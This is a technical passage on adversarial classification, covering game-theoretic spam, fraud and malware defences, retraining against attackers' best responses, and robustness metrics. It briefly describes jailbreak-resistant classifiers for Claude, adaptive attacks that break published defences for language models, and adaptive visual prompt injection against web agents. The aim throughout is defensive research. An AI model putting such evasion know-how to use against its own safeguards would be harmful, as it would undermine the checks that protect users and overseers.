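Anthropic has used simulated attacks to train classifiers that guard its Claude language models against requests for dangerous information, such as how to make chemical weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues describe the design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They wrote rules for what is allowed and forbidden, and used a language model to generate examples of each. They then rewrote the examples in other languages, in other styles and in the form of known attacks. One classifier checks what the user writes, and another checks the model's answer as it appears. In a test with 10,000 simulated attacks, the classifiers cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. On ordinary traffic, they raised the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points.

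## Planning for the attacker's next move

A classifier that defeats today's attack gives attackers a reason to switch to another one. Dalvi and colleagues simulated what happens when both sides keep adapting, using Ling-Spam and a spammer who could add words at a cost of 1 each. Every round had three steps:

1. The spammer finds the minimum-cost camouflage against the latest naive Bayes model, starting from the original spam.
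2. The designer classifies the altered mail with the adversary-aware rule, built on the same model.
3. The altered mail and the designer's verdicts become the training data for the next naive Bayes model.

The adversary-aware filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but the filter and the attacker never reached a stable outcome, and the filter's average utility kept alternating between two values.

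In an invented example, "thesis" occurs in 60% of innocent mail and "syllabus" in 50%, and each occurs in 5% of spam. Each round, the spammer adds to every message whichever of the two words has the lower log odds of spam in the current model.

| Round | Log odds of "thesis" | Log odds of "syllabus" | Word the spammer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.48 | −2.30 | "Thesis" |
| 2 | 0.51 | −2.30 | "Syllabus" |
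| 3 | −2.48 | 0.69 | "Thesis" |
| 4 | 0.51 | −2.30 | "Syllabus" |

In round 1, "thesis" looks more innocent, so the spammer adds it. All the spam now contains the word, and the model for round 2 treats it as a weak sign of spam. The spammer switches to "syllabus" and stops adding "thesis", which drops back to 5% of spam. By round 3 "thesis" looks innocent again, and the cycle repeats. (The paper says that abandoned words end up with high log odds, but it must mean low.)

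The cycle arises because each new model learns only from the latest round's mail. The simulated spammer treats the filter as plain naive Bayes throughout. Dalvi and colleagues justified this by noting that a naive Bayes model trained on the filter's verdicts performed about as well as the filter itself. They left open what happens when the spammer plans around the adversary-aware rule.

### Two ways to plan ahead

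Let θ be the classifier, A the attacker's rule for altering inputs, and U_D and U_A the designer's and the attacker's utilities. A pair (θ\*, A\*) is a Nash equilibrium if neither side gains by changing alone:

U_D(θ\*, A\*) ≥ U_D(θ, A\*) for every θ

U_A(θ\*, A\*) ≥ U_A(θ\*, A) for every A

In a Stackelberg game, the designer commits first and chooses θ knowing that the attack will depend on it. This gives a two-level optimisation:

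maximise U_D(θ, A_θ) over θ

subject to A_θ = argmax U_A(θ, A) over A

The lower level is the attacker's best response. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that this response serves as the distribution map D(θ), which describes how the data depend on the classifier.

The Nash formulation fits when neither side sees the other's choice before making its own, as when a spammer has to send a whole campaign before learning anything about the filter. The Stackelberg formulation fits when attackers can study the classifier first, as malware authors do with public scanners. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (2026) calls Stackelberg the natural choice for security for this reason. However, the Stackelberg formulation usually overstates what attackers know, since email providers and card companies don't publish their defences.

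### Solving the designer's problem

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, made the designer the leader and applied the game to email spam filtering. A simple case shows how the two levels can collapse into one. Suppose an attacker wants to lower a linear score w·x′ + b but pays (ρ/2)‖x′ − x‖² for moving the input. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best response

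x′ = x − w/ρ

which lowers the score by ‖w‖²/ρ. The hinge loss on a malicious input becomes

max(0, 1 − (w·x + b) + ‖w‖²/ρ)

This is convex, so standard solvers can minimise it. In the earlier example with weights of 0.5 and −0.3, a spam message scored 1.2. With ρ = 1, the attack lowers the score by 0.34, to 0.86, which gives a loss of 0.14. Doubling the weights would quadruple the drop, because larger weights also make it worthwhile for the attacker to move further. Under Zhou and colleagues' fixed limits, the drop would only double.

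The formula assumes that features can change by any amount, but a word is either in a message or not. Li and Vorobeychik object that Brückner and Scheffer's method needs unrestricted features and strong assumptions about losses and costs. Their own method handles yes-or-no features. They treat each malicious training input as a separate attacker and write the designer's problem, together with every attacker's best response, as one mixed-integer programme.

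Listing every possible attack would make the programme far too large, so they start with a short list of random attacks. They group the malicious inputs into 100 clusters and solve the programme for the attacks on the list. They then compute each cluster's best response to the resulting classifier, add these responses to the list and solve again, until the list stops growing.

In the main comparison, this classifier clearly outperformed an ordinary SVM, an SVM with a different penalty on its weights, and two versions of Brückner and Scheffer's method. The test favoured it, because the attackers had a limited budget, as the classifier assumed. Scale is a bigger drawback. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (2016), an early version of this work, says that a similar exact method can't handle more than 10 to 30 features.

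### Retraining on best responses

Li and Vorobeychik's second method, RAD, handles thousands of features and performed nearly as well. It works with any learning algorithm:

1. Train the classifier on the original data.
2. Compute each malicious input's best response to that classifier.
3. Add any new altered versions to the training set, labelled as malicious, and keep everything already there.
4. Retrain, and repeat until no new versions appear.

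This took between 5 and 20 rounds in the experiments. The designer runs all the rounds before deployment and needs no new labels, because each altered input keeps its original label.

When the loop stops, the training set already contains every malicious input's best response to the final classifier. Since losses are never negative,

loss under attack ≤ loss on the enlarged training set

(both measured on the training data). Keeping the right-hand side low therefore keeps the left-hand side low. The guarantee fails if the designer deletes old versions or reweights them to restore the original balance between the classes.

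The guarantee also requires exact best responses. Li and Vorobeychik's fast search optimizes one randomly chosen feature at a time and can get stuck in a local optimum, so they restart it from several points. A few restarts were usually enough. They also report that RAD did not significantly reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs, and that it performed well against several attackers who behaved differently from the one assumed in training.

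### What a feature is worth in the long run

In *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010) model a game in which the attacker, rather than the designer, moves first. The designer then retrains the same type of classifier on the altered inputs. The attacker foresees this and chooses the alteration that will benefit it most after retraining. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues use the resulting equilibrium to estimate how well a set of features will work once both sides have adapted.

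The comparison used three features, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker received a payoff of 1 for each undetected malicious input, minus a penalty for each unit of change. The initial error rates below follow from these distributions.

| Feature | Mean, innocent | Mean, malicious | Penalty | Initial error | Error at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
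| 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.45 | 11% | 13% |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 7% | 23% |

Feature 3 has the lowest error before attackers adapt, so a designer who looks only at clean accuracy would choose it. But it has the highest error at equilibrium, because attackers can change it without penalty. The penalty for changing feature 1 is so high that its error rate hardly moves. Feature 2 has the lowest error at equilibrium because it separates the classes fairly well at the start and carries a moderate penalty for changes.

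The main case study used 5,850 loan applications from an online lender. Naive Bayes was 89.95% accurate before applicants adapted. If applicants could misstate everything for free, accuracy fell to about 61%. When improving any of five credit-related features by one level cost applicants $500, accuracy was 72.28%, and using only the better half of the features lowered it to 70.92%. The lender could therefore collect half as much information with little loss of accuracy.

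The drop from 90% is less reliable. Many of the bad loans were really applications that the lender had removed for various reasons. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues made these look riskier by cutting incomes to a third, tripling debt ratios and lowering credit scores, which probably made the classes easier to separate at the start. They also worked out the attack one feature at a time, so the result only approximates an equilibrium.

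If no set of features performs well enough at equilibrium, the designer can add new features or make the existing ones harder to fake. For example, a lender could consider verifying home ownership and rerun the model with a higher cost of faking it to see whether the checks would save more money than they cost.

### Randomising the decision

Sometimes no fixed rule is stable, as in an invented app store where one app in five is malicious. Each malicious app earns its attacker $1,000 from small-scale fraud, $2,000 from medium-scale fraud or $3,000 from large-scale fraud before the store can act. Removing the app then costs the attacker $2,500 in future income and saves the store the same amount. Among innocent apps, 70% show activity that looks like small-scale fraud, 20% medium and 10% large. Wrongly removing an innocent app costs the store $1,250.

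If the store removes no apps, attackers choose large-scale fraud. The store responds by removing apps with large-scale activity, so attackers switch to medium-scale fraud. When the store also removes apps with medium-scale activity, attackers switch to small-scale fraud. The store's rule now removes only innocent apps, and removing every app would do more harm than good, so the store goes back to removing none. Attackers then return to large-scale fraud.

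Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, find the Nash equilibria of games like this. The designer draws a threshold at random and flags any input that would earn the attacker at least that much. With rewards r₁ < r₂ < … and a detection cost c_d, most of the thresholds in use have probability

(rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁)/c_d

The cost of false alarms determines where the range of thresholds starts and which option gets any leftover probability. In the example, the store removes medium and large with probability 1,000/2,500 = 0.4, only large with probability 0.4, and nothing with probability 0.2.

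| Scale of fraud | Earnings before removal | Chance of removal | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $1,000 | 0% | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | 40% | $1,000 |
| Large | $3,000 | 80% | $1,000 |

Attackers now gain nothing by switching. The store loses $1,800 per attacker, $1,000 to fraud and $800 to false alarms, compared with $2,500 under the best fixed rule once attackers have adapted. If 40% of attackers choose small, 40% medium and 20% large, the store has no reason to switch either. Medium and large then occur in the same 2:1 ratio among attackers as among innocent apps, so an app at either level is equally likely to be an attacker's.

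In this model, attackers keep their earnings even when the designer detects them. Dritsoula and colleagues say this assumption suits malicious apps and fake news but not spam, because a blocked message earns nothing.

A designer can also switch at random between two classifiers. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, suppose that the two disagree on a share Δ of inputs, and that a targeted attacker prepares an input to evade one of them. That input always gets past the classifier it targets, and gets past the other with probability 1 − Δ. With Δ = 0.4, the attacker's success rates are:

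| Attacker targets | Designer uses classifier 1 | Designer uses classifier 2 | Designer picks at random, 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Classifier 2 | 60% | 100% | 80% |

If the designer always uses the same classifier, the attacker succeeds every time. If the designer uses classifier 1 with probability 0.7 and classifier 2 otherwise, the attacker targets classifier 1. That attack also works 60% of the time against classifier 2, so its overall success rate is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 88%. The designer's best choice is an even split, and knowing the split doesn't help the attacker.

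Switching between two classifiers helps little when both are accurate. If each is wrong on 5% of inputs, they can disagree on at most 10% of them, so the attacker still succeeds at least 95% of the time. An attacker who can find an input that evades both always succeeds. In tests on Enron email, switching between classifiers with separate sets of features made the filter harder to copy, but the advantage faded as the training set grew. For indiscriminate attacks such as ordinary spam, Vorobeychik and Li found that the designer should usually use only the more accurate classifier.

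### Objections to these models

Most of these models assume that each side knows the other's costs and gains. Moderate errors in these values may not matter much. In the lending study, costs of $300, $400 or $600 gave results close to those for $500. A designer who knows much less can use adversarial risk analysis instead.

Learning the costs from attackers' behaviour is riskier than using market prices, which are harder for attackers to fake. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a follower can compute which false payoffs to imitate so that the leader commits to a strategy that suits the follower. For example, a fraudster might avoid a cheap change for a while so that the designer thinks it is expensive.

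Real attackers also make mistakes. An equilibrium strategy may not exploit those mistakes, but it can still protect the designer. In Dritsoula and colleagues' game, it guarantees the designer a minimum payoff whatever the attacker does. The app store loses $1,800 per attacker at any scale of fraud, if its cost estimates are right.

Computing an equilibrium can be intractable, but some games have a structure that makes it easier. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the designer in their game needs only threshold rules. With 20 possible attacks, each with a different reward, this cuts the number of classifiers to consider from over a million to 21. For continuous models, *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (2019) applies gradient-based optimisation to a regression model whose designer commits first. RAD does not compute an exact solution, which lets it scale to larger problems.

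A game may also have several equilibria, leaving the designer unsure which to prepare for. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, give conditions under which there is only one. In Dritsoula and colleagues' game, all the equilibria give the designer the same payoff. Where neither result applies, Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues suggest choosing features by their average or worst error across the equilibria.

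Many of these models have only one type of attacker. If type k makes up a share qₖ of attackers and has the best response Aₖ(θ), the designer can instead maximise

Σₖ qₖ U_D(θ, Aₖ(θ))

*Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (2025) studies a leader who faces K types of opponent and needs to know how each responds, but not why. The type can depend on information that both sides see, so a designer could learn, for instance, that certain sending networks attract more persistent spammers. Li and Vorobeychik's methods allow a different attacker for each malicious input. Dritsoula and colleagues' solution is harder to extend, because with two or more types of strategic attacker their game no longer reduces to a simple payoff table.

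### Retraining after deployment

Attackers will eventually find a change that the designer's cost table leaves out, so the designer needs a routine for noticing it and retraining. The first step is to log the raw input, its feature values, the score, the verdict and the classifier version for every decision. If the system picks its threshold or classifier at random, the log should also record which one it drew. Otherwise the designer can't tell an attack that got a lucky draw from one that would have worked with any draw.

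Reviewers should also label a random sample of the inputs that the classifier let through, since user reports miss some successful attacks. Suppose they check 1,000 passed messages a week and normally find 20 malicious ones. Chance alone would rarely push the count above 33, which is three standard deviations above 20, so a larger count is a good reason to investigate. Reviewers should also investigate if a single confirmed attack contradicts the cost table.

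The investigation should ask whether the change is ordinary drift. Evasion is more likely if the change began soon after a new release and is concentrated in features with large weights. If it is evasion, the designer can retrain as follows:

1. Add the new alteration to the cost table, along with any obvious substitutes.
2. Combine the new labelled data with malicious inputs from earlier periods, both altered and unaltered.
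3. Run RAD on the combined data until no new best responses appear.
4. Attack the new classifier with a fresh search, and compare it with both the version in use and a much older one.

The second step breaks the cycle. In the "thesis" and "syllabus" example, each word would appear in 52.5% of the combined spam from rounds 1 and 2. A model trained on all the mail from both rounds would give the words log odds of −0.13 and 0.05, so adding either one would achieve almost nothing. But this protection weakens if spammers rotate through many words. With ten words, each would appear in only 14.5% of the combined spam, and the log odds of "thesis" would fall back to −1.42. An SVM should do better than naive Bayes, because it sets its weights jointly and every altered message it misses adds to its loss.

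Comparing the current detector with an older version guards against slow poisoning. Li and Vorobeychik describe "boiling frog" attacks, in which attackers shift a regularly retrained detector in steps too small to notice from one version to the next. The total change does show up in a comparison with a version from a year ago.

If retraining keeps failing, the designer may need a new feature. Dritsoula and colleagues simulated a network defender who began to use a second feature, the share of a visitor's connections that failed. The defender's payoff rose while attackers didn't know about the new feature, but most of the gain disappeared once they adapted. A designer should therefore decide whether a new feature is worth adding by simulating the attacker's response, not by looking at the first few weeks of results.

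## Measuring how much robustness was gained

Expected utility is the most direct measure of whether an adversary-aware classifier was worth building, because it weights each error by the penalty the designer set. The error counts that Dalvi and colleagues published for Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,893 messages, are enough to calculate it. With the mildest penalty, each correct verdict scores 1, each missed spam message scores −1 and each blocked legitimate message scores −10.

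| Filter and mail | Correct | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked | Total utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain naive Bayes, unaltered | 2,797 | 94 | 2 | 2,797 − 94 − 20 = 2,683 | 0.927 |
| Plain naive Bayes, added words | 2,410 | 481 | 2 | 2,410 − 481 − 20 = 1,909 | 0.660 |
| Adversary-aware, added words | 2,800 | 93 | 0 | 2,800 − 93 = 2,707 | 0.936 |

The attack cost plain naive Bayes 0.267 per message, and the adversary-aware filter won all of it back.

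Under attack, plain naive Bayes scored an average of 0.660, slightly worse than the (2,412 − 481)/2,893 = 0.667 that a mail server with no filter would score. The no-filter score depends on how much of the mail is spam, so the designer has to recalculate it for each collection.

The table has no row for the adversary-aware filter on unaltered mail. By the earlier estimate, the filter would miss at least 387 of the 481 spam messages, so its average would be at most 0.732. Anyone who compared only 0.936 with 0.927 would think the protection had no downside.

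### Accuracy at different attack strengths

Designers seldom know how far attackers will go, so they need to measure accuracy at several actual attack strengths. Zhou and colleagues tested their adversarial SVMs at five strengths on a collection of web pages. They used the same attack as in their Spambase test. At strength 1, it turns each spam page into a copy of a legitimate one.

| Machine | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
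|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 0.874 | 0.769 | 0.644 | 0.534 | 0.427 |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.5 | 0.855 | 0.833 | 0.772 | 0.641 | 0.454 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 0.684 | 0.649 | 0.617 | 0.658 | 0.572 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.7 or 0.9 | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.606 |

The classifiers in the last row are almost certainly useless, even though they score higher than all the others when the attack is at full strength. Their score never changes, as it would if they labeled every page spam in a collection that is 60.6% spam.

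The other scores at full strength fit this explanation. Once every spam page is a copy of an innocent one, a classifier has to flag the same share p of both classes, apart from chance. Its accuracy is then 0.606p + 0.394(1 − p), which lies between 0.394 and 0.606. All the machines scored within that range. At this strength, a classifier can reach the maximum by ignoring its input and calling every page spam.

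Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2024), in *Massively Parallel Evasion Attacks and the Pitfalls of Adversarial Retraining*, note that researchers usually measure robustness as the gap between accuracy before and after an attack. By that measure, a constant classifier is perfectly robust. The simplest safeguard is to report false positives and false negatives separately, since a classifier that flags everything has a false-positive rate of 100%. Plotting the two constant classifiers, "all malicious" and "all innocent", alongside the real ones also helps.

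### When malicious inputs are rare

Accuracy is even less useful for fraud. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on fraud and credit-risk models, includes a set of card transactions of which 0.17% are fraudulent. A model that approves every transaction in that set is 99.83% accurate. *FraudBench* therefore uses the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). Precision is the share of flagged transactions that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraudulent transactions that the model flags. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold for flagging a transaction changes.

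PR-AUC also has a drawback, because it averages over thresholds the designer would never use. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert et al., 2026), a benchmark of Windows malware detectors, instead uses one fixed threshold for each detector. For the six of its 30 detectors that the researchers could tune, that threshold gives a 1% false positive rate. This is closer to how a company would run a detector, though 1% may still be too high. In fraud detection, for example, a 1% rate would produce almost 10,000 false alarms in a million transactions with 1,700 frauds.

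### What evasion costs the attacker

Error rates depend on which attack the tester ran. The average minimum cost of evasion, which Chen and colleagues used for their trees, measures robustness by the attacker's cost. For each malicious input x, the tester finds c\*(x), the cost of its minimum-cost camouflage, counting zero if the input already gets through, and then averages these costs.

The mean can rank classifiers wrongly. Suppose ten fraudulent orders would each earn a fraudster $50. Against classifier A, nine of them cost $5 to disguise and the tenth costs $955, for a mean of $100. Against classifier B, all ten cost $60. A has the higher mean, yet evasion pays for nine orders out of ten against A and for none against B. The share of inputs for which evasion still pays captures this:

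(1/n) Σᵢ 1[c\*(xᵢ) < ΔUᵢ]

where the bracket counts 1 if the cost is below the gain on that input and 0 otherwise.

This share is sensitive to errors in the estimated gain. If the orders are actually worth $65, B's share rises from 0% to 100%. The designer should therefore plot the share over a range of gains, which is also the first step in working out where robustness breaks even.

Inputs that can't be altered to evade the classifier make the mean evasion cost infinite. Leaving them out makes the classifier look easier to evade than it is, so the median is a better summary if such inputs are a minority. Unless the tester used an exact search, each measured cost is only an upper limit on the minimum cost of evasion.

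### Calibration under attack

A classifier is calibrated if, among the inputs to which it gives a 90% probability of being malicious, about 90% are. Calibration matters whenever the designer uses the probabilities, for instance to apply a utility threshold or to decide which transactions a person should review.

Attacks worsen calibration even when the classifier still ranks inputs sensibly. In the two-word example, plain naive Bayes gives a message with both "free" and "thesis" a 40% probability of being spam. After every spammer starts adding "thesis", 93% of such messages are spam. The filter built on the assumption that every spammer does this gives them a 93% probability, which is correct under attack and much too high without one.

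To check calibration, the tester groups inputs by their predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each group with the share that is actually malicious. The result depends on how much of the test mail is altered, so the tester has to repeat the check for each attack condition. Good calibration doesn't show that a filter can tell spam from legitimate mail, because a filter that gives every message the overall spam rate is perfectly calibrated.

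Meyers and colleagues suggest also counting the misclassifications a model makes with more than 99% confidence, because a reviewer who checks only uncertain cases would never see them. In their experiments with kernel SVMs on simulated data, repeatedly retraining on attacked inputs did not reliably prevent these errors, even though the two classes were separable by construction.

### Four test conditions

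Whichever measures the designer picks, they need figures from four conditions:

1. **No attack.** The test inputs are unaltered.
2. **The assumed attack.** The tester applies the alterations that the designer planned for, generated afresh for the test inputs.
3. **A different attack.** It uses changes missing from the cost table, a larger budget or another method of search.
4. **A recomputed attack.** The tester searches for the best response to the finished system, including its preprocessing, its thresholds and any random choices.

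The two-word example shows how much results can differ between conditions. In the table, the assumed attack adds "thesis" to every spam message that contains only "free". The different attack replaces "free" with "gratis", which the filters don't track. In the last column, the spammer knows the finished filter and adds "thesis" only if it helps.

| Filter | No attack | Assumed attack | Different attack | Recomputed attack |
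|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain naive Bayes | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Certain of the attack | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Uncertain about the attack | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

The filter that assumes the attack is certain performs best under the condition it was built for, but no better than guessing under the other three. A spammer who studies it stops adding "thesis". The published single-round tests of Dalvi and colleagues' filter cover only the second condition. Zhou and colleagues tested the first and third conditions, but not the fourth.

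The fourth condition is necessary because any defence moves a classifier's weak points. An attack computed for the old classifier still targets the old weak points, so it can fail even if the new ones are just as easy to reach. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that researchers regularly break published defences against evasion with variants of simple, known attacks. It then adapts attacks to 12 well-known defences for language models and breaks all of them, fully or substantially. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that browse the web, first with a fixed attack and then with one that the attacker refines separately for each defence over up to ten rounds of queries.

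This kind of testing is still uncommon for the data that fraud and intrusion detectors use. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that researchers have rarely evaluated attacks against defended models.

The third condition is still needed when the attack is recomputed, because the search covers only the alterations the tester allows. If the tester had allowed "gratis", the last filter's 0.85 would have dropped to 0.45. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect on Android malware detectors, using an attack that learns which pieces of code from innocent apps to add to a malicious one. Detectors hardened against an older attack remained highly vulnerable to this one, and hardening protected them less as attackers gained alterations that the defender hadn't used in training.

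When comparing two attacks, McFadden and colleagues allow both the same alterations. Otherwise a tester can't tell whether the stronger attack searches better or just has more alterations to choose from. As another precaution, *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* tests with attacks that take 20 gradient steps, four times as many as the attacks used in training, and gives some of them a larger budget than the training assumed.

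The designer should retest under all four conditions after each retraining. McFadden and colleagues found that updating a hardened detector with newly labelled apps restored the accuracy it had lost to drift but made it less robust.

### Splits, error bars and time

A small gain in any of these measures may be chance. On the card transactions with 0.17% fraud, Zeng and colleagues report a PR-AUC of 0.683 ± 0.189 without an attack and 0.598 ± 0.262 with one, over three runs. The drop of 0.085 is far smaller than the spread, which is large because the test set contains so few frauds. They use a tenth of the data and test on a fifth of that, or about 5,700 transactions. Roughly ten of these are fraudulent, so catching one more changes recall by about ten percentage points.

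Repeating the split shows how unstable a result is, but it doesn't create more fraud cases. The designer should test the old and new classifiers on the same splits and report the spread of the difference between them. Some splits are harder than others for both classifiers, and taking the difference removes much of that variation.

Random splits also tend to overstate a classifier's performance, because near-copies of training inputs end up in the test set. In Zaro's intrusion data, the near-copies are records from the same attack session, which have almost identical statistics. Zaro reran the experiment with the earliest 70% of each type of traffic for training and the rest for testing. The neural network's worst-case detection rate under moderate alterations fell from 0.909 to 0.803, while the random forest's fell only from 0.998 to 0.985. The false positive rate for both rose from 1.0%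 to 1.6%, although Zaro had set the threshold to allow 1%.

The gap can be much larger over years. Ponte and colleagues trained 30 detectors on programs from 2017 or earlier and tested them on programs from 2019 to 2022, in four-month windows. The table compares two of the detectors, EMBER GBDT, which uses boosted trees on features designed by experts, and MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. The first two columns are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and the third summarises detection under attacks of increasing size.

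| Detector | At deployment | Later years | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER GBDT | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |

The first column alone gives a designer no reason to prefer either one. However, the benchmark measures the effects of time and attack separately. All the attacked programs came from the original test set, so there is no score for altered malware from later years.

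### Altered objects and altered feature vectors

Ponte and colleagues alter working programs, for example by overwriting unused bytes in the header or inserting data from innocent software. Many other tests alter only the list of feature values. This is easier, but McFadden and colleagues point out that the altered list may not correspond to any working program. Removing a feature can mean removing the code that makes the malware work.

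If the designer has only feature values, the attack must respect the rules that link them. Zeng and colleagues tested three ways of respecting these rules, using the same neural network and the same limit on each change. The table gives the average number of altered records that changed the network's classification and satisfied all the rules.

| Treatment of the rules | Loan applications | Online payments |
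|---|---|---|
| Ignore them, then discard invalid records | 3.7 | 0 |
| Repair the record after each step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 |
| Repair it, and change only what the attacker controls | 2,832.3 | 4.3 |

Discarding invalid records makes the loan model look almost invulnerable, but only because the attack rarely produced valid loans. One way to repair these records was to recalculate the monthly instalment from the amount, interest rate and term. In the payments case, most of the danger disappeared when the attack was limited to features an attacker could realistically change, because the model relied heavily on features outside the attacker's control.

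Before any records were discarded, the loan model's PR-AUC was 0.105 in all three cases, about the lowest possible when 20% of loans default, so it could not have revealed the problem. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend reporting PR-AUC together with the number of valid successful attacks.

The treatment of invalid records can reverse a ranking of models by robustness. Under a different attack on the payments data, the neural network was the most robust of three models and boosted trees the least. After Zeng and colleagues discarded the invalid records, boosted trees were the most robust and the neural network the least. Neither ranking is enough to decide which model to deploy, because they didn't run a version of this attack that repairs records as it goes. They also used the same limit on changes for every feature after rescaling, so the limit doesn't reflect how hard each feature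 is for an attacker to change.

Testing on altered real objects avoids invalid records, but the results can still mislead. One neural network in EXE-Bench, BBDnn, scored 0.79 under attack, nearly as high as the boosted trees. Ponte and colleagues suspect this is partly because it reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a program and so misses much of the inserted data. An attack designed around that limit might do far better. The benchmark also leaves out adversarially trained detectors, because even the fastest published method took 5.7 days to train on a smaller dataset.

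### Bounds from the training data

All these tests measure robustness only against the attacks that testers thought to run. In *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025) instead derive limits on the risk under attack from the training data alone. The designer specifies a region around each input that contains every alteration to guard against. An input counts as an error if the model is wrong at any point in its region. The limits therefore hold even if an attacker recomputes the attack, as long as the altered input stays inside the region.

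They develop the method for support vector regression, which predicts a number by drawing a band that should contain the true value. After training on N points, the designer counts those that meet either of two conditions:

- part of the point's region lies outside the band
- one of the versions of the point used in training lies exactly on the band's edge

The first condition counts errors on the training data. The second corrects for overfitting, because points on the edge hold the band in place, and a band that depends on many of them follows the training data too closely. If the count is s, then with confidence 1 − β

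ε_low(s) ≤ risk under attack ≤ ε_high(s)

The two limits depend only on s, N and β, and they close in on s/N as N grows.

Campi and colleagues checked this on NASA data from a scale-model aircraft in a stall, predicting lift from the aircraft's angle. They trained on 1,350 points with β = 0.0001 and treated the variation between flights as the attack.

| Training | s | Limits on the risk | Estimate from other flights |
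|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 108 | 4.8% to 12.0% | 7.6% |
| With altered points | 14 | 0.2% to 2.9% | 1.4% |

Training on altered points made the band 18% wider and cut the upper limit on the risk by three-quarters. Both risk estimates lie within the limits, but this check is rough because Campi and colleagues got the estimates by multiplying the error rate on four other flights by four, hoping that the sources of over- and underestimation would roughly cancel out.

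The designer can resize the regions and recalculate the limits without retraining, which gives a curve of risk against attack strength. If training used alterations outside the region being tested, only the upper limit remains valid.

The guarantee rests on three main assumptions. First, the training points must be independent draws from a single distribution, and future inputs must come from the same distribution before anyone alters them. Second, the region must contain every change the attacker makes. Third, training must solve a convex problem that adds a penalty for each violated constraint, which is true of linear SVMs but not of neural networks or decision trees.

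For spam and fraud, the first assumption is the weakest, because attackers launch new campaigns as well as disguising old ones. The limits also apply to the error rate over malicious and innocent inputs combined. An upper limit of 2.9% would therefore be of little use for the card transactions, where a model that missed every fraud would have an error rate of only 0.17%.

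## Choosing the assumed attack strength when robustness costs accuracy

A classifier built to withstand a strong attack can make more mistakes than an ordinary one when the attack is weak or never comes. For example, suppose a classifier uses a single feature that is normally distributed, with mean −1 for innocent inputs and mean 1 for malicious ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The two classes are equally common, and the classifier blocks every input whose value is above a threshold t. An attacker can lower the feature by 1, which moves the malicious mean to 0.

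Write Φ(z) for the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Then

clean accuracy = ½[Φ(t + 1) + Φ(1 − t)]

accuracy under attack = ½[Φ(t + 1) + Φ(−t)]

Accuracy is highest when the threshold t is halfway between the two class means. This midpoint is 0 without an attack and −0.5 with one, so no single threshold is best in both cases.

| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
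|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.841 | 0.671 |
| −0.25 | 0.834 | 0.686 |
| −0.5 | 0.812 | 0.691 |

Let q be the share of malicious inputs that attackers alter. Innocent inputs stay the same, so overall accuracy is (1 − q) times the clean accuracy plus q times the accuracy under attack. If a change to the classifier loses L in clean accuracy and gains G under attack, it pays when

q > L/(L + G)

Moving the threshold from 0 to −0.5 lowers accuracy by 0.029 when attackers leave malicious inputs unaltered and raises it by 0.021 when they alter them, so the move improves overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than about 58% of malicious inputs.

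Moving the threshold only from 0 to −0.25 improves overall accuracy once q exceeds 33%, but moving it further, to −0.5, helps only once q exceeds 80%. Clean accuracy is almost flat near its peak at 0, so a small first step barely reduces it, while accuracy under attack is still rising. With q at 50%, the best threshold is −0.21, which gives an overall accuracy of 0.760, compared with 0.756 at 0 and 0.752 at −0.5.

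### Break-even points on web spam

The same test works on published results. Zhou and colleagues trained their adversarial SVMs on about 3,500 web pages, using 254 features that count how often each byte value occurs. The table shows accuracy on unaltered pages and at an actual attack strength of 0.5, where each spam page moves halfway towards a legitimate one. In the runs with the restrained SVMs, the ordinary SVM scored 0.871 on unaltered pages and 0.659 under attack. In the runs with the free-range SVMs, it scored 0.874 and 0.644.

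| Machine | Unaltered | Strength 0.5 | Beats the ordinary SVM when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.1 | 0.873 | 0.699 | 0% |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.3 | 0.870 | 0.748 | 1% |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.5 | 0.855 | 0.772 | 12% |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.7 | 0.841 | 0.773 | 21% |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.9 | 0.822 | 0.749 | 35% |
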